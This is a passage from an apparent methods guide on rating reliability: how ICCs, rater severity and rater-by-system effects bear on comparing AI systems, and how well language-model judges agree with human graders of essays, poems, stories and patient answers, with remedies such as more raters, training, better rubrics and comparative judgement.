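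In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and their ratings were often negatively related to how much the teachers' pupils learned. Measures of teaching are noisy, though Hardy and Kim argue that even expert ratings with low reliability carry meaningful information. Random noise attenuates a correlation, pulling it towards zero, so it could hide a positive relationship but would not produce a consistently negative one.

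### Answers for patients after back surgery

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* (Kara and Işık, 2026) compared the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on several scales with very different reliabilities. Lumbar fusion is an operation that joins bones in the lower back. Each model answered the same 30 questions from patients, such as when they could shower. Three neurosurgeons scored all 90 answers on four-point scales without knowing which model had written each one. "Quality" is the sum of the scores for clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety.

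| Scale | ICC for the mean of three (95% interval) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.768 (0.640 to 0.850) | 15.01 | 14.56 | 15.03 | 0.012 |
| Completeness | 0.590 (0.420 to 0.720) | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy | 0.500 (0.300 to 0.650) | 3.76 | 3.69 | 3.84 | 0.158 |
| Patient safety | 0.494 (0.290 to 0.650) | 3.77 | 3.69 | 3.82 | 0.129 |
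| Clarity | 0.445 (0.210 to 0.620) | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.77 | 0.084 |
| Relevance | 0.353 (0.080 to 0.550) | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.63 | 0.129 |

The last column shows the results of testing whether the three models differ, corrected for testing six scales. Kara and Işık consider comparing the models' average scores defensible, but they call the findings on clarity, relevance and patient safety "provisional" because the ICCs for those scales are below 0.50.

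A low ICC alone doesn't justify discounting a difference between averages. Random rating error spreads out the scores for individual answers, which raises the standard error and makes a significant result harder to obtain, but it doesn't systematically raise one model's average above another's. Ten Hove and colleagues list a loss of statistical power among the consequences of low reliability.

If each model had answered its own set of questions, the number of questions needed to detect a given true difference would be proportional to 1/ICC. Compared with noise-free ratings, the study would need 1.3 times as many questions for quality and 2.8 times as many for relevance. The confidence interval for the relevance ICC corresponds to a range of 1.8 to 12.5 times as many.

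The real loss may have been smaller, because the models answered the same questions. If errors on different answers were independent, we would expect two models' relevance scores to correlate at no more than about 0.35, their reliability. The three pairs of models had rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.59. This may be partly because each surgeon marked down every answer to certain questions. The ICC counts such reactions as error, but they cancel when the models are compared question by question. With only 30 questions, this explanation is plausible but not established, and the surgeons' severity may also make the reliability estimate of 0.353 slightly too low.

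Kara and Işık are still right to be cautious about relevance, mainly because the corrected *p*-value for it is 0.129. The models may still differ in relevance, since the study could reliably detect only moderate differences. Even if the result had been significant, low power would be a reason for caution. Small true differences reach significance mostly in samples that exaggerate them, so the estimated gap would probably be too large.

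The greater weakness affects every scale, including quality, which had an ICC of 0.768. Kara and Işık averaged the three surgeons' scores before testing, so their tests do not allow for a rater-by-system effect, in which individual surgeons favor particular models. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove such an effect, because the models' styles differed. For example, ChatGPT's answers averaged 294 words and Claude's 462. Gemini scored 0.21 points below Claude for completeness. The standard error of that gap would be at least 0.08 if the rater-by-system variance were 0.01, and at least 0.14 if it were 0.03.

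Each surgeon's average score for each model would help settle this, as the separate raters' averages did in Huang and colleagues' study of product proposals. Without those averages, the finding that Gemini's answers were less complete holds for these three surgeons but is less certain for surgeons in general.

Kara and Işık also used the scores to judge single answers. They flagged any answer that at least one surgeon scored 2 or lower for accuracy or patient safety. Two answers met this criterion, both from Gemini and both about wound care, and the other two surgeons gave each a 3 or 4. Kara and Işık treat the flags as a reason to review the answers rather than as proof of harm. This is sensible, since the single-rater ICCs for accuracy and patient safety were only about 0.25. The flags are also weak evidence about Gemini, because two flags placed at random among the 90 answers would fall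 on the same model about a third of the time.

### What NIST recommends

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that could have been in the set.

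This distinction determines which sources of error the standard error should include. The invented comparison of two systems includes the term 0.25/100 because it treats the prompts as a sample of similar prompts. If the team cared only about the particular outputs it had collected, that term would disappear, and the standard error without a rater-by-system effect would fall from 0.095 to 0.063. Benchmark accuracy lies between these cases, because a system may answer the same question differently next time. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

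NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates generalized linear mixed models as one promising option. These extend the mixed models described earlier to outcomes such as right or wrong answers. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, often with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data.

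They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Running each question again would therefore help an evaluator more with the fallacies, and adding new questions would help more with the tables.

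These benchmarks have answer keys, so the published analysis needs no term for raters. Applying the same advice to open-ended outputs means adding them:

rating = system + prompt + rater severity + rater-by-system effect + other interactions + random error

The evaluator should state which of these terms the analysis treats as samples from a wider population. For example, treating the prompts as a sample but the three raters as fixed supports a claim about new prompts scored by the same three raters.

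*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies another explicit model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of hateful comments. The model predicts the log-odds that a rater will choose one category over the one below it, based on how hateful the comment is, how demanding the question is and how severe the rater is. It corrects for rater severity even when raters see different comments. Its basic form has no rater-by-system term, so an analyst using it to compare AI systems would have to add one. Any model needs enough raters to estimate that term.

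### Choosing by use and lower bound

The table applies the earlier formulas to the lower confidence bound of the ICC for the mean of each output's ratings. It assumes that the same raters score every output, so the ICC should measure consistency. The second column gives the chance of correctly choosing the better of two random outputs. The third gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between systems, as a multiple of the number needed with noise-free ratings, when each system has its own prompts.

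These figures are cautious, because the true ICC is probably higher than its lower bound. The cut-offs for action are judgement calls and should be stricter when a mistake would have serious consequences. Even when the lower bound is excellent, a comparison of systems also needs a gap that is clear when the analysis treats raters as a sample, and most raters should agree on the gap's direction.

| Lower bound | Judging one output | Comparing two systems | Correlating with another measure |
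|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 50%: do not use the scores | Trust a clear gap, but read nothing into the lack of one | Report the raw correlation and do not correct it |
| 0.2 | 65%: do not act on single scores | 5 times as many prompts | Ceiling of 0.45: a low correlation may be mostly noise |
| 0.5 | 75%: use scores to make a shortlist, then look again | Twice as many prompts | Ceiling of 0.71: report raw and corrected values |
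| 0.8 | 85%: use for low-stakes choices | 1.25 times as many prompts | Ceiling of 0.89: noise has a modest effect |
| 0.9 | 90%: use for most choices, and re-rate close cases | 1.1 times as many prompts | Ceiling of 0.95: noise matters little |

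## When a language model does the grading

Few projects can afford several human raters for every output, so many use a *model judge*, a language model that scores the outputs instead. Reports may then call the judge "reliable" on the strength of any of three measurements:

- *Self-consistency* is how closely a model's scores match when it grades the same items again.
- *Agreement between judges* is how closely different models' scores match.
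- *Agreement with people* is how closely a model's scores match those of human raters.

A language model's consistency with itself and its agreement with other models are easy to measure because doing so requires no human raters, but only its agreement with human raters shows whether it can replace them.

### Why judges can agree with each other and not with people

Suppose several models score a set of stories, and the variance in each model's scores has these invented parts.

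| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Quality, as human readers on average see it | 0.20 |
| A liking for polished prose that all the models share | 0.50 |
| The model's own lasting preferences | 0.20 |
| Random differences between runs | 0.10 |

If one model grades the stories twice, its two sets of scores correlate at 0.90, because everything except the random differences repeats. Scores from two different models correlate at 0.70, because they share only quality and the bias toward polish. Only 0.20 of the variance in a model's scores reflects readers' opinions, so those scores correlate with the readers' true average at √0.20, or about 0.45.

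An ICC calculated from the models' scores counts the shared liking as item variance, because the liking raises every model's score for the same stories. Adding more models doesn't help much. The average of an unlimited number of them would have an ICC of 1, but its correlation with the readers would be only √(0.20/0.70), or 0.53. Human raters can share a bias too, like the raters in the first section who all scored poems by length. Models seem especially prone to this, since developers train them on much the same text with similar methods.

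### Twelve judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured all three quantities on the same set of essays. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

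| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 60.2% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% |

These components imply that two runs of the same judge correlate at about 0.91, and single runs of two different judges at about 0.72, or 0.60 if severity counts as error. But individual judges correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Averaging all twelve judges would raise the correlation with the human scores to about 0.58.

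A model's self-consistency also depends partly on its settings. Its *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into its output, and Sunkavalli used 0.7, a common choice. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38 and 100 per cent of the differences between runs, depending on the model. One judge then gave identical scores every time, but this did not make it better at grading.

Noise in the human scores explains some of the low agreement with people. The essays came from websites where pupils submit practice work, and each has one human score of unknown reliability. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test with 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each marked. Depending on the set of essays, the best models' scores correlated with one marker's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two markers' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. So the best models were closer to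 a trained marker than the Brazilian figures suggest.

Correlation also does not measure severity, the most visible difference between the judges. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than the human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The judges' averages spanned 219 points, yet these two models had nearly the same correlation with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53). On the English essays, the two trained people's averages never differed by more than 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent. A range across eleven models will usually be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

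At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite was so strict that it would have failed 56 per cent of all the Brazilian essays despite passing scores from human graders. Sunkavalli then corrected its scores for severity, using 100 essays with known human scores. This reduced the wrongful fails to 10 per cent of the essays, but another 16 per cent now passed when they should have failed. The correction removes a judge's general strictness but not its disagreements with human graders about particular essays.

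Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. A school that upgraded its judge halfway through the year could see scores drop sharply even if its students were writing as well as before. For the same reason, these severity figures may not apply to newer models.

### Poems, judged by where they appeared

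Essay markers at least have an official rubric. For poems, researchers first have to decide what would count as grading them correctly.

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used publication venue as the standard. It took 90 poems from a 2015 study by Lamb, Brown and Clarke. Thirty had appeared in *Poetry*, a leading magazine, and 30 in magazines that pay five to ten dollars a poem. The other 30 were chosen from an online forum for beginners because they had received no positive comments. Under this standard, a perfect judge would rank the three groups in that order.

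Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each ranked the poems in batches of 15, with five from each source. Over 100 batches, each poem appeared about 17 times, and its average position determined its final rank. Claude 3 Opus's quality ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with venue, which means at least 74 of the 90 poems were in the correct third. The best result from non-experts in the 2015 study was 0.38.

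That 0.38 comes from the people's ratings of novelty. Their ratings of quality correlated with venue at −0.33, so they tended to prefer the forum poems. This doesn't necessarily make them bad judges, because a poem's venue reflects an editor's taste, current fashion and perhaps the poet's reputation, as well as the poem's craft. Readers who like plain, rhyming verse may disagree with the editors of *Poetry* without making a mistake.

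Given the correlations of 0.87 and −0.33 with venue, the model's quality ranking and the readers', each divided into thirds, could have correlated with each other at no more than about 0.18. Claude 3 Opus was therefore a poor judge of quality by the standard of what these readers enjoyed.

The 0.87 may also reflect more than literary judgement. The prompts asked for each poem's author and title beside its score, so the models probably saw the poets' names. The magazine poems may also have been in their training data. And much of the 0.87 came from the easiest part of the task, which was separating published from unpublished poems. The model separated the two kinds of magazine much less clearly. On a scale where 15 is the top position in a batch, poems from *Poetry* averaged 11.7, those from the smaller magazines 9.1 and the forum poems 3.3.

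When Claude 3 Opus categorised the poems one at a time instead of ranking them, it was right for 60 per cent of them, and the correlation fell to 0.57. Ranking makes a model use the whole scale, and averaging 17 positions removes most of the noise.

Sawicki and colleagues report "inter-rater reliability" of 0.90 to 0.99. Each figure comes from ten runs of one model on the same 15 poems, so it measures the model's self-consistency. The figures are also for the mean of all ten runs; for a single run, the ICCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.94. Both models date from the first half of 2024 and are now very old, so their results, good or bad, are weak evidence of what current models can do.

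### Stories, judged by readers

An August 2026 study that used readers' opinions as its standard got much weaker results. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent models. Readers and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them.

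For the human stories, the judge's scores correlated with the readers' at 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These are *Kendall's tau* values, which are usually lower than values of the rank correlation used in the poetry study. A tau of 0.31 corresponds to roughly 0.45 on the poetry study's scale, so the gap between the studies is smaller than it looks, though still large.

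Part of the remaining gap may be noise, because each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. If a single reader's rating had a reliability of 0.25, as in the invented example in the last section, the average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of about 0.42. A perfect judge's scores would then correlate with that average at only 0.65, and one more reader's scores at about 0.32. On that assumption, the judge did better on elaboration than an extra reader would have. Its result for surprise is poor, unless the readers also disagreed with each other about surprise. Language adds some uncertainty, because 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers and could choose to read the stories in translation.

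The judge's scores were also bunched near 5. Its averages for the human stories were 4.77 for surprise and 4.90 for creativity, which left little room to rank them. It gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for creativity, so no correlation could be calculated for those scores. The readers rated the two groups almost the same for creativity, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones.

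Tutone and colleagues call this "self-preference", but none of the AI stories came from a Llama model. It looks more like a preference for AI writing in general, which several judges could share. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in *POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026), did not show this preference. It gave human poems an average of 4.22 for overall quality and the best model's poems 3.20. But the human poems included famous works, which a model might recognise without the poet's name.

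Which model does the grading can matter as much as whether a model is used at all. In a pilot for *POEMetric*, agreement with human experts was 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.44 for GPT-4o. The other two models' scores for overall quality were also about a third as spread out as Gemini's.

### When a panel is unanimous

A common precaution is to use several judges and trust the items on which they agree. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* tested this on a small scale, with three model judges assessing analogies and "blends", new concepts that combine two unrelated things such as opera and documentary film. The ICCs in the last section, 0.48 to 0.67, were for the judges' mean score. The equivalent ICCs for a single judge are only 0.24 to 0.40, so model judges don't always agree closely with each other either.

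One of the researchers then made 150 of the same judgements without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel's majority on 66 per cent. Agreement was 75 per cent on the 96 judgements where the panel was unanimous, which means it was only 50 per cent on the other 54. Unanimity was therefore a useful signal, but the researcher still rejected one unanimous verdict in four. With only one human rater, we can't tell how many of those rejections came from a bias the judges shared and how many from the rater's own quirks.

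More human raters would have helped, as another study shows. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to explain in one sentence what a speaker meant at various points in interviews with mathematics teachers. Three trained people rated each of 60 explanations on three criteria. The ICC was 0.49 to 0.55 for one person and 0.74 to 0.78 for the mean of three. Four people took turns as raters, so these consistency coefficients are slightly too high. About half the variance in a single person's ratings is noise here, and a model may disagree with one person only because of that noise.

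But some of the model judge's disagreements with the group followed a pattern, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored explanations on how faithful they were to the interview. One speaker had exclaimed that something was a lot, and a model explained that the speaker was astonished. The three people rated this explanation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it the equivalent of a 2 because the speaker had not explicitly mentioned astonishment. In another case, the judge gave full marks to an explanation that repeated the topic of a remark but missed its point. Running the same judge more times would not have corrected either score.

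Han and colleagues recommend using model judges to eliminate weak models rather than to choose the best one. The judge and the human raters ranked the same two models lowest, but this is weak evidence because the overall rank correlation of 0.60 is based on five models and has a *p*-value of 0.28. The judge's coherence score, which Han and colleagues found the most useful overall, was at its maximum for 59 of the 60 explanations. Four of the five models had average coherence scores within 0.006 points of each other on a five-point scale, so their order on that measure is almost meaningless.

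### A human average is not a second rater

Many studies compare a model's scores with the average of several people's scores. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, checked GPT-4o's scores for science-fiction stories by averaging the ratings of nine students into one human score per story. The human average is a sensible target for a model judge, but it is a mistake to enter that average and the model's score into an ICC as if they came from two interchangeable raters.

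The ICC assumes that the raters come from one pool and make errors of about the same size. Comparing a model's grades with the average of nine people's grades breaks both assumptions, because the model doesn't come from the same pool as the people and the average has a ninth of one person's error variance. The coefficient therefore depends on how many people the researchers averaged.

This example uses the variance components from the last section, 0.25 for items and 0.60 for one person's interaction and random error. It ignores severity and assumes a model judge is somewhat worse than a person, with an error variance of 0.80. The consistency ICC for two sets of scores is their covariance, here 0.25, divided by the average of their variances.

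| Compared with | Model judge | One more person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| The mean of three people | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| The mean of ten people | 0.37 | 0.43 |

In every row, the model agrees with people less well than another person does. The fair comparison is between figures in the same row. The model's agreement with the mean of three people (0.33) is higher than the agreement between individual people (0.29), so a report that compared those two figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

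Statistical software also reports an average-rater ICC for the pair, which is 0.50 when the model is paired with the mean of three people. This is the reliability of a score that averages the model's score with the three people's mean, and hardly anyone uses such a score.

The correlation between the model's scores and the human average is easier to interpret as a single summary figure, provided the report also gives the average difference between the two and the reliability of the human average.

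### The alternative annotator test

One can ask whether the model matches the group of human raters at least as well as a member of the group does, instead of looking for a high enough coefficient. In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned this question into a procedure called the *alternative annotator test*. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items.

1. Leave out one person.
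2. For each item, check whether the model or the left-out person comes closer to the remaining people's scores. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and the same share for the left-out person.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's, after giving the model a small allowance because it is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

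Rater A gave poem 4 in the first section a 2, B gave it a 4 and C gave it a 3. Suppose a model gives it a 3. We can compare the model with A by how closely each agrees with B and C. The model is one point from B and matches C, while A is two points from B and one from C, so the model agrees with them more closely than A does on this poem.

The test compares the model and the left-out person against the same group. It also uses individual ratings, so the noise in human scores doesn't count against the model alone. But its result depends on how it measures closeness. With squared distance from the other raters' scores, a judge that gave every poem a 3 without reading it would pass, given enough poems like these six. It does at least as well as A on all six poems, and at least as well as B and C on four each. A and B each do at least as well as the judge on three poems, and C does on four.

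A judge that gives every item a 3 succeeds because a score in the middle of the scale is never far from anyone's. Some of the judges described above gave nearly every item the same score. A simple safeguard is to leave out each person in turn, as before, and also compare correlations across items, because a judge whose scores never vary has no correlation with anyone.

Sunkavalli's English essays allow a similar comparison, although two human raters are too few for the full test. The error here is the typical distance from one trained person's score. On one of the four sets of essays, the best of the eleven model judges had a smaller error than the second trained person, at 2.63 points against 2.74. On the other three sets, the second person had the smaller error, and the widest gap was 1.88 points against 3.54. This comparison slightly favours the models, because it picks the best of the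 eleven for each set after the results are known.

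## Improving and reporting a rating study

If a pilot produces a low ICC, the study leader can collect more ratings, train the raters, rewrite the rubric, ask for comparisons instead of scores, or correct the scores statistically. These remedies address different causes of disagreement, so it helps to look for the cause first.

### More raters or more items

Averaging over more raters is the simplest way to improve reliability because it doesn't require knowing why the raters disagree. Differences in severity and taste partly cancel out in the mean, as does random error. If one rater's scores have an ICC of 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.50 for the mean of three raters and 0.75 for the mean of nine.

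| Raters per item | Reliability of their mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.77 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 therefore takes nine raters per item, and reaching 0.90 takes 27. Averaging the ratings does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

When scores vary for several reasons, planners can use *generalizability theory*. A generalizability study estimates a variance component for each source, such as raters, writing tasks and their interactions. A decision study then uses those components to predict the reliability of untried designs, so a school can find out whether a third rater or a third essay would improve the reliability of its grades more. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the theory to an examination in Chinese.

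With a fixed budget, more ratings per item means fewer items. Suppose a team can collect 300 ratings for each of two AI systems, and every rater scores the same number of outputs from each. The options below for dividing those ratings use the invented variance components from the earlier comparison of two systems (0.25 for items, 0.15 for severity and 0.60 for interaction and random error).

| Prompts per system | Ratings per output | Reliability of one output's score | Standard error of the difference between systems |
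|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The design with the least reliable scores for single outputs compares the systems most precisely. Rating error adds 0.60/300 to the variance of a system's average in every row, but the choice of prompts adds less as the number of prompts grows. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where rating every document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

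The single ratings should still come from many people, since some raters may favour one system. At least three raters should also score a shared subset of the outputs, because the ICC can't be estimated from single ratings alone.

By contrast, simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggest that, for a fixed budget, using fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could make comparisons between models more reproducible. Pandita and colleagues also found that the best number of raters per item could be large. For conversations rated for safety, it rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation tracked each rater across items.

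The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Pandita and colleagues' figures measure how far a model's ratings fall from people's ratings, and noise in people's ratings doesn't cancel out when those distances are averaged. Suppose model A predicts every item's true score exactly and model B is always half a point off. Measured against one human rater per item, with the error variance of 0.75 from the example, the average error would be about 0.69 for A and 0.80 for B. Against the mean of ten raters, it would be 0.22 for A and 0.51 for B, which makes B's weakness much easier to see.

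Rating more items improves a comparison of systems' average scores more than adding raters per item does. The extra raters are more useful when the goal is to judge single outputs or to test how closely a model judge matches people.

### Training the raters

Training addresses misunderstandings of the task and the scale, and it can reduce differences in how severely raters grade. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the few randomised tests, in which 75 professors of public health were assigned to watch an 11-minute training video or no video. The video explained the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals, on which 1 is best and 5 still means "good".

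The professors then scored four one-line descriptions of proposals, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. The agreement ICC for one rater was 0.89 with the video (95 per cent interval 0.71 to 0.99) and 0.61 without it (0.32 to 0.96). Trained professors chose the official score 74 per cent of the time and untrained ones 35 per cent. Professors who had reviewed grants before were no more accurate than beginners, so checking that raters know the scale is better than relying on their experience.

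In the study by Sattler and colleagues, professors rated descriptions taken word for word from the official definitions of the scores, so the task tested whether they knew the scale, not whether they could judge research. The researchers call their results a probable best case, and cite ICCs of 0.2 to 0.4 from earlier studies of full proposals. Even with many raters, the confidence intervals are wide because there were only four items.

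In other studies, the gain in reliability from training raters ranges from large to almost none. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC for ratings of junior doctors' teaching rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. In *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)*, which tested a scoring sheet for research on medical images, the ICC was 0.43 for trained raters (0.13 to 0.67) and 0.39 for untrained ones (0.12 to 0.63).

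A small training study can establish little, as the pilot *Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows. It trained three experienced instructors to rate a conversational technique for discussing medical simulations with learners. The training took about two hours online and gave immediate feedback on each practice rating. The instructors then scored 22 audio clips, with these ICCs over two rounds.

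| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency among raters | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with two experts | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Nobody tested the instructors before the training, so we can't tell from the pilot how much they improved. Setnik and colleagues say that the confidence intervals are wide, but they don't report them or state whether the ICCs are for a single rater or for the mean of several raters. Correlations between pairs of trainees averaged 0.63, which suggests the ICCs are for a mean. If so, the confidence interval for the overall ICC of 0.81 is about 0.61 to 0.92, using the formula for consistency. The changes between rounds are small compared with the width of that interval.

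One trainee's scores correlated at only about 0.25 with each expert's, while the other two trainees' scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.68. With three raters, one person can change the result considerably. Setnik and colleagues suggest that a programme might drop such a rater, or ask what the rater sees that the others miss. Dropping the rater would raise the ICC, but the result would then apply only to people who already agree.

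A study leader should measure reliability before and after training, using new items the second time so that raters cannot rely on memory. Some teams instead train until the ICC reaches a target, such as the 0.80 in *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of reflective writing. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but the final practice ICC is likely to overstate the raters' reliability, because training can stop when the estimate is high by chance.

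### Rewriting the rubric

Vague instructions can be fixed with a clearer rubric. In *Developing, evaluating and validating a scoring rubric for written case reports*, Cyr, Smith and colleagues (2014) started with a form that had seven five-point scales and replaced it with one that described what each level of work looked like. Three pairs of teachers at a medical school scored 83 students' reports with both versions. The ICCs are for the mean of two raters.

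| Pair | Reports | Old rubric (95% interval) | New rubric (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0.79 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.87 (0.74 to 0.94) |
| 2 | 29 | 0.38 (−0.35 to 0.71) | 0.64 (0.23 to 0.83) |
| 3 | 21 | 0.90 (0.77 to 0.96) | 0.89 (0.74 to 0.96) |

The new rubric seems to have helped most where agreement was worst, although the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. But the second pair's ICC for how well students discussed costs fell from 0.50 to 0.13.

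After another revision, Cyr and colleagues reported a higher ICC of 0.93, but this is for the mean of five raters and corresponds to about 0.73 for one. The lead researcher had also chosen the seven reports to include both good and poor ones, which raises an ICC even if the rubric is no better.

A rubric can also raise agreement by narrowing what raters measure. Suppose a poem earns one point each for having 14 lines, a regular rhyme scheme, at least two similes, a title and no spelling mistakes. Careful raters will agree almost perfectly, but a dull greeting-card verse could score 5 while a fine poem in free verse might score 2.

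Suppose one rater's count has a reliability of 0.95, and the features themselves correlate at 0.40 with readers' average opinion of the poems. The count then correlates with that opinion at 0.40 × √0.95, or 0.39. One reader's overall impression has a reliability of only 0.25, but it is a better measure of what readers think because it correlates with their average opinion at √0.25, or 0.50. The mean of three readers' impressions correlates with it at 0.71.

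People who favour *analytic rubrics*, which score each criterion separately, can reply that this example only shows a bad choice of criteria. Setnik and colleagues argue that a well-designed rubric spells out what experts notice, though raters still need training to notice it themselves. An analytic rubric also fixes the weight of each criterion in advance, which prevents two raters from reaching opposite verdicts because one values originality and the other values craft.

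Some countable features are part of the task. In the Chinese examination that Song and colleagues studied, students told a story from four pictures, and a story had to cover all four to earn the top score. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) reports how well two certified raters agreed on essays from the same examination. On all four writing tasks, they agreed better about whether students had completed the task (weighted kappas of 0.72 to 0.92) than about overall quality (0.57 to 0.87). With 30 essays per task, this evidence is only suggestive. But *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) cites earlier research in which overall scores tended to be more reliable than fine-grained ones.

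More detailed wording can also settle a reasonable disagreement by simply choosing one answer. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) started with a rubric for stories in which a 3 meant "some complexity" without enough depth in certain areas. The revised version added instructions to look at characters, plot, themes and setting, and to score an ambitious story as more complex even if it did not fully succeed. Sensible readers could disagree about whether a failed attempt at complexity counts. Model judges agreed with one another better when they used the revised rubrics.

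A study leader can check whether a new rubric has narrowed what the scores measure by asking a few qualified readers who have not seen it for their overall opinion of some items. If the rubric raises the ICC but lowers the scores' correlation with those opinions, it has made the scores more consistent but a worse measure of what they were intended to capture.

### Comparing instead of scoring

In *comparative judgement*, raters see two items at a time and choose the better one. This removes differences in severity and in how raters use a scale, because nobody assigns a score.

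The *Bradley-Terry model* turns the choices into a scale. It gives each item a strength λ, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one item wins. As Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, write it, the probability $p_{ij}$ that raters prefer item *i* to item *j* satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

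Suppose poem P beats poem Q in 15 of 20 comparisons, and Q beats R in 12 of 20. The odds are 15 to 5 and 12 to 8, so P's strength is log 3 = 1.10 above Q's, and Q's is log 1.5 = 0.41 above R's. The model places P 1.50 above R and predicts that P would win 82 per cent of comparisons with R, although nobody has compared the two. With many items, software finds the strengths that make each item's expected number of wins match its actual number.

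When a rater compares two poems, the rater's severity cancels out because it lowers both scores equally. If the poems' qualities are λᵢ and λⱼ and the rater's severity is *s*, the difference is (λᵢ − *s*) − (λⱼ − *s*) = λᵢ − λⱼ. Taste doesn't cancel, so a rater who dislikes rhyme will still choose the unrhymed poem.

Several studies have found that raters agree more when they compare items than when they judge each one separately. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), workers recruited online judged pupils' short answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 when they sorted the answers into categories and 0.80 when they compared answers with each other, and accuracy rose from 73 to 86 per cent. The questions had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to open-ended work such as poems. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also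 found that raters agreed more when they compared image captions than when they rated them directly.

The advantage of comparing responses directly over scoring them separately can depend on what raters are judging. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two model judges assess six candidate responses to each of 300 situations. On one kind of judgement, their results correlated at 0.71 with direct comparisons and 0.36 with separate scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 1.6 judgements per response with comparisons and seven with scores. But separate scores for general quality were fairly reliable, at 0.59 to 0.78. These figures measure the models' agreement with each other, not with people.

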